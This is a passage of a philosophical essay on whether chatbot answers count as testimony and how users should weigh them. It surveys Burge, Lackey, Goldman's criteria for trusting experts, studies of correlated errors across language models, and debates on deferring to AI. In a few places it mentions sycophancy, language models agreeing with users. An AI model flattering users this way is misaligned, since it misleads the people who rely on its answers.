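Burge considered machines in a 1998 paper on computer proof and other minds. Its main example is the four colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to 1,834 cases, which a computer checked and no person could have checked step by step.

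*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2025) recounts the dispute over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the theorem relies on the empirical premise that carefully written programs are reliable, and so treats the computer as a piece of scientific equipment. Burge disagreed, arguing that mathematicians rely on memory whenever they use a result they proved last week, without first testing their memory. He considers memory a resource for reasoning, and thinks people may rely on such resources unless something suggests a fault. Burge holds that the same is true of the program's print-out.

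Duede and Davey agree, because the program did what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, only faster. At any moment Appel and Haken could in principle have said which case it was checking and how. This isn't possible with a trained neural network. Suppose a mathematician trains a network to recognise four-colourable graphs, finds no errors when testing it, and then runs it on the 1,834 cases, all of which it classifies as four-colourable. According to Duede and Davey, the mathematician now has strong inductive support for the theorem but lacks the entitlement that Burge describes, since nobody can say how the network evaluated the graphs. They take the same view of language models, except where a program that people understand can check the model's proof.

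Burge later weakened his view about a priori warrant, meaning warrant that doesn't derive from sense experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that he came to think it was a large mistake to hold that testimony could supply purely a priori warrant, because hearers have to perceive the words. But he kept the default of trust, which is the part that matters for chatbots.

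Opacity can't be the whole reason for denying chatbots default trust, because nobody can say what a mathematician's brain is doing at a given moment either, and Burge still lets us take the mathematician's word. On his account, a tool can qualify for default trust by carrying out our own reasoning for us, and a speaker can qualify by being rational. Duede and Davey give good grounds for thinking that a language model isn't such a tool. Whether it is rational in the required sense is disputed, and Graham's doubts about the link between rationality and truthfulness would apply to it as well.

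### Answering for what one says

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman trace the hearer's right to believe a speaker to the act of telling. In "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005), Moran contrasts telling people something with leaving evidence for them to find. A photograph supports a conclusion whatever anyone intends by it. A speaker who tells a passenger that the last train has left gives an assurance, which is a reason to believe because the speaker freely takes responsibility for its truth. Hinchman, in "Telling as Inviting to Trust" (2005), treats telling as an invitation. A hearer who accepts it gains a right to the belief if the speaker is trustworthy and the hearer isn't ignoring signs to the contrary. According to *Testimonial knowledge and content preservation*, the two views share the idea that speakers take on a special kind of responsibility for what they assert.

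It is hard to find anyone who gives this assurance for a chatbot's answer. The developers never considered that particular answer, and chatbots usually carry a notice that they can make mistakes, which comes close to declining responsibility.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that the machine can't give the assurance either. They start from the widely shared view that machines cannot be morally responsible for what they do. They add the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, on which asserting something means committing oneself to defend it with reasons, to accept what follows from it and to act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and leave, doesn't grasp the claim and so can't mean it. On this account, speakers must answer for what they assert. Machines cannot, so Sparrow and Flenady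 conclude that machines cannot assert anything and that their outputs give nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person vouches for the machine.

Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this testimony gap because someone has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it. They also think concern about what machines do can distract people from the gap. For example, critics of autonomous weapons object to letting a machine decide whom to kill, but Sparrow and Flenady argue that it would be no better if the machine only listed targets and soldiers routinely attacked them.

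However, Sparrow and Flenady's comparison with a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things weakens their conclusion. Brandom accepts that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. The listener is reasoning from the fact that the parrot squawked, not taking its word. If that inference is sound, the outputs of a reliable AI are not worthless, and a person who vouches for the AI mainly contributes the knowledge that it is reliable. Sparrow and Flenady accept that it may be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have observed that the machine is reliable over time. They say that responsibility for the resulting belief rests with the person who forms it, and that person could be an ordinary user. So their case is strong against trusting machines by default but weak against trusting them on the basis of evidence.

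Their remark that ChatGPT can report facts about the word "red" but cannot stop at a red light is also out of date, since AI agents now act on the conclusions they state. The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on the remark.

The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) describes how hearers benefit when speakers are responsible for what they say. People who assert something stake some of their reputation on it, which lets others keep track of who is reliable about what. Others can also cross-examine them. The essay is mainly about people who publish AI text as if they had written it, and its complaint is fair in that case, because the person who posted the text may be unable to answer questions about it. The complaint has less force for someone using a chatbot directly. That user can ask follow-up questions, and testers keep records of how each model performs, but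 the chatbot still has nothing to lose by being wrong.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that assurance and truth don't always go together. Suppose someone overhears a conversation through a wall. The speaker has given them no assurance, yet they seem to have as good a reason to believe the statement as the person it was meant for. An unreliable speaker's assurance, however sincere, is a poor guide to the truth. If reliability is what matters, a statement can be a good basis for belief even if nobody vouches for it.

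### Whether there can be testimony without a speaker

In *Learning from Words* (2008), Lackey describes a schoolteacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately, out of a sense of duty. The pupils come to know that humans evolved from earlier species, although the teacher doesn't believe it. Lackey concludes that people learn from speakers' words rather than their beliefs, so a reliable statement can be a source of knowledge whatever the speaker thinks.

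This seems to make room for machines, which may have no beliefs at all. So does Lackey's definition of testimony, which Freiman (2024) discusses in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. On that definition, an act of communication is testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, or if someone reasonably takes it to do so. Yet Lackey holds that only persons can testify, because they have intentions, desires and motives of many kinds. That restriction fits poorly with the case of the teacher, whose beliefs about evolution make no difference to what the pupils learn. It may be easier to defend as a point about hearers, who have to consider motives when they rely on a person but not when they rely on a thermometer.

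Freiman finds similar restrictions throughout the literature and traces them to the assumptions that a testifier must have intentions, be assessable as a responsible agent, and be the kind of thing that can be trusted. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she grants that a passenger who learns that the voice is automated still has a good basis for believing the announcement.

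An earlier paper, Freiman (2023), *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, proposes the category of "technology-based beliefs" for such cases, which fall between philosophical work on instruments and theories of testimony. Philosophers who write about instruments ask how a driver can learn from a fuel gauge that the tank is half full. They discuss the reliability of the gauge and of the driver's eyesight, but say little about instruments that produce sentences. Theories of testimony deal with sentences but assume a human speaker.

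The 2024 paper adds the concept of AI-testimony. To count as AI-testimony, an output must state a proposition or let the hearer infer one. An AI must generate it, and an algorithm must deliver it with no other person directly involved. The hearer must also experience it in much the same way as a statement from a person. A recorded announcement doesn't qualify, and neither does a phone reading out a message from the user's brother, because the brother composed the message.

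Under Freiman's definition, the hearer gains knowledge if the conditions hold and the statement is true. As worded, the definition is too permissive, because it doesn't require the system to be reliable or the hearer to have any reason to believe the statement. If a model made two mistakes in a derivation that happened to cancel out, its correct answer would still count as giving the reader knowledge. The concept is better suited to identifying a kind of source than to explaining when to believe it.

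Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, similarly complains that defining AI-testimony leaves the hard questions about relying on it unanswered. Bell also thinks the definition may exclude cases it should cover. Suppose a student uses an AI to generate several essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and submits it. The professor sees that an AI wrote the essay but still learns something about Soviet media from it. Because the student selected the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony.

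Bell proposes instead that we reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are. Scientists use models in this way, and Bell adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of when an analogy supports a conclusion. The model and its target must share the features the conclusion depends on, and no known difference between them may undermine that dependence. Someone choosing between two human experts should compare their track records, look for a consensus and consider their biases, because these are evidence of who is likely to be right. They are equally relevant to a choice between two AI systems, whether or not the systems have intentions.

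Among people, default trust plausibly depends on speakers being sincere or having something to lose if they are wrong, and Bell lists both among the human properties that have no counterpart in AI systems. By this method, advice about choosing between experts carries over to machines, but the right to believe without evidence does not, at least without further argument.

### What depends on the answer

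If AI output isn't testimony, the default of trusting testimony doesn't cover it, and a reader needs evidence that the system is reliable, as with an instrument. Freiman summarises Ernest Sosa's view that people have a kind of default justification for trusting their senses but need a rational basis for trusting instruments, which they get by using an instrument repeatedly and finding that it works. A reader with such evidence may believe an AI's answer whether or not the system can testify. The dispute over testimony therefore matters most for readers who have no evidence about whether the system is reliable.

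Even if AI output is testimony, the reader may not be entitled to believe it by default. Lackey thinks hearers need positive reasons to believe human speakers too. On her hybrid view, the speaker's statement must be reliable, and the hearer must be competent to assess testimony, have no undefeated defeater and have some positive reason for accepting the statement. Unlike reductionists, she doesn't require that reason to justify the belief by itself, because the speaker's reliability provides part of the justification. The reason only has to make acceptance rational from the hearer's point of view.

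Lackey supports this with the case of someone who sees an apparent alien drop what looks like a diary in English in a forest. The finder has no reason to distrust the diary, but also no idea whether aliens use these words as people do, value truth, or keep diaries as a kind of fiction. Lackey thinks the finder would not be justified in believing the diary, although anti-reductionists seem committed to allowing that the finder would be.

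The first users of chatbots were in a somewhat similar position, but few users are now. Someone who has used a system for months knows that it uses words normally and is usually right about everyday matters. This may satisfy what Lackey's account requires of the hearer, but it doesn't guarantee that the statement is reliable. Suppose the user asks one question of a kind the system handles well and another of a kind it often gets wrong, and has the same modest reasons for believing each answer. On her hybrid view, only the first belief can be justified, but the user may not notice any difference between the two. The view is a plausible account of justification, but it gives limited help to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

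### What would defeat the default

Even if the default extends to machines, it lapses when the reader has a defeater. Some defeaters suggest that the answer is false, as when a handbook gives a different melting point. Others suggest that the source is a poor guide to the truth, as when a jury learns that a witness was asleep at the time. Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, can be a defeater of this second kind. A reader who has told the system which answer they hope for has reason to discount its agreement.

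Most users also know, more generally, that these systems make mistakes and that the mistakes can read as well as the correct answers. If this knowledge defeated default trust in every answer, it would defeat default trust in people too, because everyone knows that people lie and misremember. The fluency of the errors doesn't change that by itself, since a mistaken friend may speak as confidently as a well-informed one. But fluency does weaken a safeguard. A hearer who trusts by default is supposed to stay alert for signs of trouble, such as the hesitation that Hume mentions, and readers of AI arguments often miss errors. How much this matters depends on how many errors the systems make.

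General knowledge of a source's reliability can defeat trust in a particular answer, even if it gives no reason to doubt that answer more than any other. If a jury knows that a witness gets four identifications in ten wrong, it has reason to doubt each one, even without knowing which are mistaken. The system in the earlier example answered 98% of routine questions and 60% of hard ones correctly. For most purposes, it is still reasonable to trust by default at a 2% error rate, but not at 40%. Readers can't learn which rate applies from a notice that the system "can make mistakes."

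General knowledge of AI errors therefore defeats default trust in some answers but not others, and it does so more readily when the question needs a lot of reasoning. Suppose each step in a ten-step derivation has a 98% chance of being right, the errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. The chance that all ten steps are right is then 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

Still, reasoning-heavy questions are not all alike. The best models are now highly reliable on well-specified mathematical problems, and a reader who knows this can answer the general worry about trusting them on such problems. Recall can also be riskier than reasoning when the subject is obscure, as when ChatGPT invented an origin for the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis.

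Often the reader can't tell what kind of question they are asking. Anti-reductionists don't count ignorance as a defeater, but a reader who knows that error rates vary widely has more than ignorance to go on. Let q be the probability, by the reader's own estimate, that a question is one of the hard ones. With the rates from the example, the probability that the answer is right is

**0.98 × (1 − q) + 0.60 × q = 0.98 − 0.38q**

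A reader who wants to be at least 90% confident can believe the answer only if q, the chance that the question is hard, is no higher than about 0.21. If q is 0.25, confidence falls to 88.5%. So a reader can lose the justification for trusting an answer by default even when the question is probably routine.

Evidence that the system does well on questions of that kind can make the answer believable again, but the belief then rests on the evidence and no longer needs the default. For questions with a high or very uncertain error rate, reductionists and anti-reductionists therefore give the same advice. They still disagree about easy questions, such as the melting point of gallium. An anti-reductionist who extends the default to machines will let a newcomer believe the system's answer at once, while a reductionist will first ask what the newcomer knows about the system.

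## Trusting an expert whose reasoning one cannot judge

Trusting advisers by default doesn't help when two of them contradict each other, because nobody can rationally believe both. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, therefore sets aside the dispute about default trust. He asks instead whether a novice who can't tell which of two disagreeing supposed experts is right can still have good reason to trust one more than the other.

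John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on an expert blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that the layperson may have other reasons to trust the expert. A patient who can't follow a doctor's reasoning may still have reasons to think it is good. Goldman lists five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

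Chatbot users often have only one adviser and must decide whether to believe it. The same five kinds of evidence are relevant, though several are weaker when the adviser is a machine.

### Learning from an argument one cannot follow

An expert's argument can support a belief in two ways. One is direct argumentative justification, in which the hearer gains good reason to accept the premises and to think they support the conclusion. Readers who can check an AI's derivation about the two medical tests have this kind of justification.

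Novices can seldom judge an expert's argument for themselves. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can. Many of an expert's premises are esoteric, and novices are also badly placed to judge how well the premises support the conclusion.

Indirect argumentative justification requires less of novices, who only have to infer from how the experts argue which of them knows more. In Goldman's main example, one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, while the other never rebuts anything. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct. But superior knowledge would explain the pattern, and the expert who knows more is more likely to be right.

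Goldman also considers how quickly and smoothly each expert replies, which may suggest that the expert had already worked out an answer to the objection. He considers this sign "far more tenuous", because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer's point that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as in the courts.

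Quick answers to objections and a polished manner are weak signs of expertise in a person, and weaker still in an AI. They support trust only if expertise is the best explanation for them, and an AI's fluency has another explanation. If a person answers ten objections in a row without hesitating, they likely know the subject well. A language model answers almost any objection within seconds because its developers trained it to produce replies, whether or not it has a good one. Developers also compete to sell systems that write well, so an AI's polish may reflect that competition rather than expertise.

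A novice can still check the parts of an AI's argument that don't require expertise. Someone who knows no probability theory can notice that a test's sensitivity is 90% in the first paragraph and 95% in the third. Such an inconsistency is a good reason to doubt the conclusion. Finding none is a much weaker reason to accept it, since the serious mistakes may all be in the parts the novice can't judge.

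### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats degrees and professional licences as a form of expert agreement, because they show that established experts found someone competent. We can usually infer more from a person's credential than the exam tested, since people who can pass a medical exam have also learned a good deal that isn't on it. An AI's exam result supports a narrower conclusion. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored almost perfectly on research mathematics but did less well on Epoch AI's research tasks.

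The appraiser may itself be an AI, because researchers often have one language model mark another's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this practice on two large public collections of model answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Each judging model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A user who relies on a published score therefore needs to know which person or model marked the answers.

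Information about experts' interests is often easier for a novice to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors did. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that AI may have an advantage here because the systems operate without social or economic pressures. But their developers do face such pressures. A company earns more if users like the answers and come back, so it has some incentive to leave sycophancy uncorrected. Comparing rival systems may not reveal this bias, because rival companies have the same incentive. Goldman sees the same difficulty with biases that affect a whole discipline, since a novice then can't tell how much weight to give its members' agreement.

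He thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. In 2000, only someone with special training could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, someone who can't diagnose a broken air conditioner can see that it works after the repair. Repeated successes of this kind are unlikely to be luck, since the expert had to pick the right answer from a great many possible ones.

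Reputation is a poor substitute for a track record. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argued in 2013 that "an expert says so" is a weak argument in general, citing research in which experts' judgements were only slightly better than chance and worse than simple decision procedures. That research covers some fields much better than others and hardly applies to predicting eclipses, for example. It still gives a novice reason to ask for an adviser's track record, even when the adviser is human.

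An AI's answers can pass the same test when they lead to something the user can observe, such as a program that runs. Many answers that depend on reasoning can't be checked this way. A patient who asks how likely he is to be ill will eventually find out whether he is, but that one outcome can't show whether the percentage was correct. Someone who asks which of two plans is better will see only the results of the plan they choose. Even when an AI has a good record, the user still faces the reference-class problem of deciding which past questions are similar enough to the new one to count.

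### When a second opinion adds anything

That leaves the agreement of other experts, which anyone can now check in a few minutes by putting the same question to three companies' chatbots. If all three give the same answer, how much more confident should the user be?

Goldman answers with the likelihood ratio. Let X be the first adviser to assert a claim and Y the second. The evidence that both assert it has the likelihood ratio of X's assertion alone, multiplied by a factor for Y:

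**factor for Y = how often Y agrees when X is right ÷ how often Y agrees when X is wrong**

If X is a guru and Y believes whatever X believes, Y agrees with X 100% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The factor is 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing, and neither does that of a thousand other followers. The factor is also 1 for someone who goes along with X only 80% of the time, if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

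Y's agreement adds evidence that X is right if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong, even if Y isn't fully independent of X. Two witnesses who saw an event separately meet this condition. So does a scientist who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws and finds none, because the scientist would have caught at least some mistakes.

Suppose two language models, X and Y, each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Before the user consults Y, the odds that X's answer is right are 4 to 1. How much Y's agreement should raise those odds depends on the correlation between the two models' errors, which ranges here from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

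| Correlation of errors | Y agrees when X is right | Y agrees when X is wrong | Factor | Odds after agreement | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Y is equally accurate in all three rows, so the user can't tell from its accuracy alone how strongly its agreement with X supports X's answer. Disagreement is again the stronger evidence, lowering the probability that X is right to 50% in the first two rows.

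The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may presume experts are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman rejects this, because people in the same field often learn from the same third parties. There is even less reason to presume that language models are independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One problem case is a follower who chose the guru carefully. If sensible people follow only gurus with good records, the number of followers is some evidence of a guru's reliability, even if the followers never check a particular claim. Goldman's calculation leaves this out because it treats the guru's reliability as already known. This exception helps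 little with chatbots, because two models that make the same mistake haven't chosen each other as sources.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Researchers can measure this dependence by giving many models the same questions. Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected by chance. Models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, and also when both were more accurate, even if different companies had built them.

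*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure from a test of 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, so a user would have done better to ask that model than to go with the majority.

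More recent models from different companies also share many of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers to a question was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts the correlation, ρ, into the number of independent judges that would carry the same statistical information as n dependent ones:

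**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4**

So the second and third models together added the equivalent of less than half an independent judge. The strong models' errors were only weakly correlated with those of five smaller, weaker models, at about 0.07 on average. Adding the weaker models to a panel therefore brought in more independent information but also more mistakes, and the majority vote of the three strong models remained the most accurate, at 93.3%.

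Users who want a second opinion may assume that another company's model is the obvious choice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that this helps less than one would hope. They studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models have error rates p₁ and p₂, that share is

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Two models that accept 10% and 5% of false claims would both accept 0.5% of them if their errors were independent, and 5% if the better model erred only where the other did. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of openly available models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, taking the second model from a different family lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to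 8.9%. With another method, that share was slightly higher for mixed pairs. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family, so accuracy is the first thing to look for in a model used for a second opinion.

Some errors that two models share can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But they may also share an error by accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, which can't be distinguished from both being right without an answer key.

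Agreement among models is still some evidence that an answer is right. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. Statistically, they amounted to about two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.99% that independence would predict. But a single model was right only about 68% of the time, so unanimity raised the odds of being right from roughly 2:1 to 10:1. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority opinion of 100 people, and some pairs were open to dispute, so a few of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings.

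The type of question greatly affects how often every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on competition mathematics and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen also gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in two forms. With multiple-choice options, there was no question that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on ten. This is probably partly because some model in a large group is likely to guess the right option. People rarely give chatbots options to choose from, so the result for written answers is closer to their situation.

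Yet *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families never all gave the same wrong answer on any of 530 mathematics problems. This is compatible with Chen's result, which counts problems on which every model failed, even if their wrong answers differed. A user who sees four different answers knows that something is wrong, so the danger comes from models that give the same wrong answer.

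Suppose again, as in the earlier example, that Y fails on 60% of the questions that X gets wrong, but that the questions now have many possible answers. If Y gives X's wrong answer in 87% of those shared failures, as on the Colombian law questions, agreement raises the odds that X is right from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If it does so in only 10%, agreement raises the odds to 60 to 1. Matching answers to a long calculation are therefore much better evidence than matching answers to a yes-or-no question, provided no common mistake leads to the same number.

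Such shared mistakes do occur. On six of 198 science questions, the four models in *LLMs as a Jury* all gave the same answer and were marked wrong. Two of these answers were correct but in an unexpected format. On another question, all four gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. On a different one, they all named the right compound but left out its arrangement in space. The models had the same habits about what a complete answer looks like. Asking several models the same question does little to expose a shared habit or assumption, but a user may find one by asking what assumptions each answer depends on.

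The two formatting cases also suggest that when several strong models all give answers that differ from the official one, the official answer may be wrong. Some of the correlation among the most accurate models in the other studies may therefore come from faulty answer keys, though those studies don't show how much.

### Whether an AI's verdict should replace the user's own reasons

Suppose the evidence shows that a system is much more reliable than the user on a certain kind of question, and the user has worked through one such question and reached a different answer from the system's. Should the user give weight to both opinions, or drop their own?

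Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski defend the second option, known as preemption. Raz developed the idea for practical authority, using the example of two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. They agree to act on the arbitrator's decision and not to go back to the reasons they presented. Zagzebski applies this to belief. She argues that when an authority is more likely than I am to reach the truth, its verdict should replace my own reasons rather than be added to them. Lange calls the corresponding view about machines AI preemptionism.

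The main argument for preemption is based on track records. For example, the AI might answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the user 60, with independent errors.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 54 | 6 |
| User wrong | 36 | 4 |

The user and the AI disagree on 42 questions, and the AI is right on 36 of those. If the user always defers, 90 answers will be right. If the user overrides the AI in a third of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, the user will on average lose 12 right answers and gain two, which lowers the total to 80.

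This is a good argument against overriding a better source on a hunch, but it doesn't show that the user should discard their own reasons. Someone who weighs the evidence correctly will side with the AI whenever the two disagree, because the odds are 6 to 1 in its favour. This person also gets 90 answers right, but has a better idea of which ones to rely on, because the AI is right in 54 of the 58 cases where they agree (93%) and in 36 of the 42 where they disagree (86%). A user who ignores their own opinion has to treat all 100 answers as 90% likely to be right.

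Weighing the AI's answer against other evidence also lets the user take account of information that the AI lacked. A patient, for example, may have forgotten to mention a drug he takes. If the AI's verdict is right nine times in ten, the user's evidence must favour the opposite answer by more than 9 to 1 to overturn it. Ordinary disagreement is much weaker evidence than that, but a relevant fact missing from the question might be strong enough.

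A defender of preemption can reply that people tend to overrate their own reasons when they weigh evidence, and that a simple rule of deferring may protect them from this. The dispute then depends partly on how well users can tell when to override the AI. In the example, the AI is wrong in only one disagreement in seven, so a user who overrides it needs a way to find cases in which it is wrong more than half the time.

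Lange rejects AI preemptionism for other reasons. A system's general success can make it seem infallible, so users assume it has already considered whatever they know. Systems that also select what people read can lock them into beliefs they have little chance to question. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an opaque system's diagnosis has no reasons she can examine. This last objection applies more to a system that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give reasons for almost anything. A chatbot user has to worry instead about whether those reasons reflect how the chatbot reached its answer.

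Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which an AI's output is one reason to weigh together with the user's others. In practice, the user defers to a system of proven superiority unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
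- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

This view is closer to preemption than it sounds, since a user who finds that none of the four conditions holds simply defers. It also depends on users noticing when a condition holds. They can notice disagreement by asking another source, but recognising that a question lies outside a system's domain may take the expertise they lack. Lange argues that the view helps professionals keep their skills, because they must stay alert for such problems. But if a system is nearly always right, they may get too little practice at spotting problems to stay good at it.

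Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for this kind of deference. The closest are narrow tools, such as medical imaging systems that have gone through clinical validation and let doctors question odd results.

### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

The dispute about preemption depends on the assumption that an AI can be an epistemic authority, meaning a source whose superior position on a subject gives others a special reason to believe it. Rico Hauswald argues that some systems can be. On his functional account, as Lange presents it, authority depends on being better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Authority in this sense is relative to a person, so a system might be an authority on conditional probability for most patients but not for a statistician. Expertise requires meeting an absolute threshold, so someone can be an authority for a beginner without being an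 expert.

Other accounts demand more, such as Goldman's, which defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. If machines have no beliefs, none of them meets this definition. Lange argues that accounts requiring belief must be wrong, because AI systems plainly already serve as authorities. This doesn't follow, because people can treat a source as an authority when it isn't one. Hauswald's case is stronger where tests show that a system is more reliable than the people who consult it.

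*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high accuracy doesn't make an AI system an expert, because genuine expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. It therefore rejects the idea that people are obliged to rely on an accurate system's predictions. But a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking can form with it a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority. This fits a radiologist who knows an imaging tool's weaknesses, but it is less helpful to a patient using a chatbot at home, who probably lacks the knowledge needed to form such an agent.

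Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer a similar denial by the philosopher Boisseau. They argue that people who compare AI with human experts need to show only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If they are right, a user can accept everything that *Experts or Authorities?* claims about understanding and still have good reason to believe a system's answer.

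Understanding still affects how far that reason extends. A statistician who understands why a formula works can often tell when it doesn't apply. If a system is accurate without such understanding, its record supports trusting it on questions like those it was tested on, but less so on unusual ones. The same would be true of a person who had memorised the formula without understanding it.

Even an accurate adviser may not settle what someone should do. In a 2025 talk, *Credible LLMs*, Löschke contrasts trustworthy advisers with credible ones. A trustworthy friend cares about the person who asks and may consider their whole life, so the friend's advice can be reason enough to act. Löschke doesn't expect this of an expert adviser, and proposes credibility as the standard for language models. By that standard, a patient may accept a system's figure for the chance of illness and still have to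 decide what risks to take.

### What deference cannot give

Some people want to understand why an answer is true, as well as to know what it is. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has come to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. If the friend is right, Eleanor may well know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why.

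According to Hills, someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, put that explanation in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons for themselves, and do the same in similar cases. People can't acquire these abilities just by accepting what a reliable source says. Hills thinks the abilities matter in ethics because people should be able to justify their actions to others and to act for the reasons that make an action right.

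Hills's critics point out that deferring can still be the responsible choice. Paulina Sliwa, for instance, defends asking others for moral advice, which can be sensible when people suspect self-interest is distorting their judgement. This objection doesn't undermine Hills's distinction, because a person can be right to ask for advice and still lack understanding afterwards.

The distinction also applies outside ethics. A patient deciding on treatment may need only the correct probability of having the disease after two positive tests, but a medical student needs to understand how that probability depends on how common the disease is. The student can check this understanding by changing the problem so that one person in ten is ill and working out the new answer without help. An AI's explanation may be a good way to learn the method, but a student can be convinced by it and still be unable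 to solve the changed problem.

Mathematicians also want something that deference can't provide. In "Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability" (2009), Kenny Easwaran asks why they don't accept certain arguments that make a result overwhelmingly probable. For example, a standard test checks whether a large odd number is prime by trying randomly chosen smaller numbers. Each trial has at least a three-in-four chance of exposing a number that isn't prime, so the chance that such a number passes 20 independent trials is at most 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Most published proofs are more likely than that to contain a mistake.

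Easwaran answers that a proof should be transferable, meaning that any relevant expert can become convinced of the result just by considering the steps. The probabilistic argument isn't transferable, because someone who reads the list of 20 numbers can't tell whether the author chose them at random or picked ones for which the large number would pass the test. The reader has to trust the author about how they were chosen.

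If an AI says a theorem is true but gives no proof, even experts have to rely on the system's record. If it writes out a complete proof, they can check each step without trusting the system. The proof also helps people who can't follow it. When several mathematicians have each checked it step by step, their agreement is better evidence than the same number of chatbots repeating the result, because each mathematician had a chance to find a mistake.

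## Why fluent wording misleads differently for recall and for reasoning

Most people who ask an AI a hard question cannot check its reasoning, but they do notice how the answer reads. Goldman thought a smooth manner was a weak sign of expertise. How weak depends on what produces the fluency, which differs between recalling a fact about gallium and reasoning for a page about two medical tests.

### Three things called fluency

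Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, define processing fluency as the subjective ease with which someone processes a stimulus, such as a sentence. Some psychologists study it by varying how easy a statement is to read, for instance by repeating it or printing it in a stronger colour. Others time how quickly people's own answers to a problem come to mind. Neither method measures polish, the clear and well-organised prose that AI systems produce. Polish is a property of a text that someone else wrote, and a reader can enjoy a polished solution without knowing how to solve the problem.

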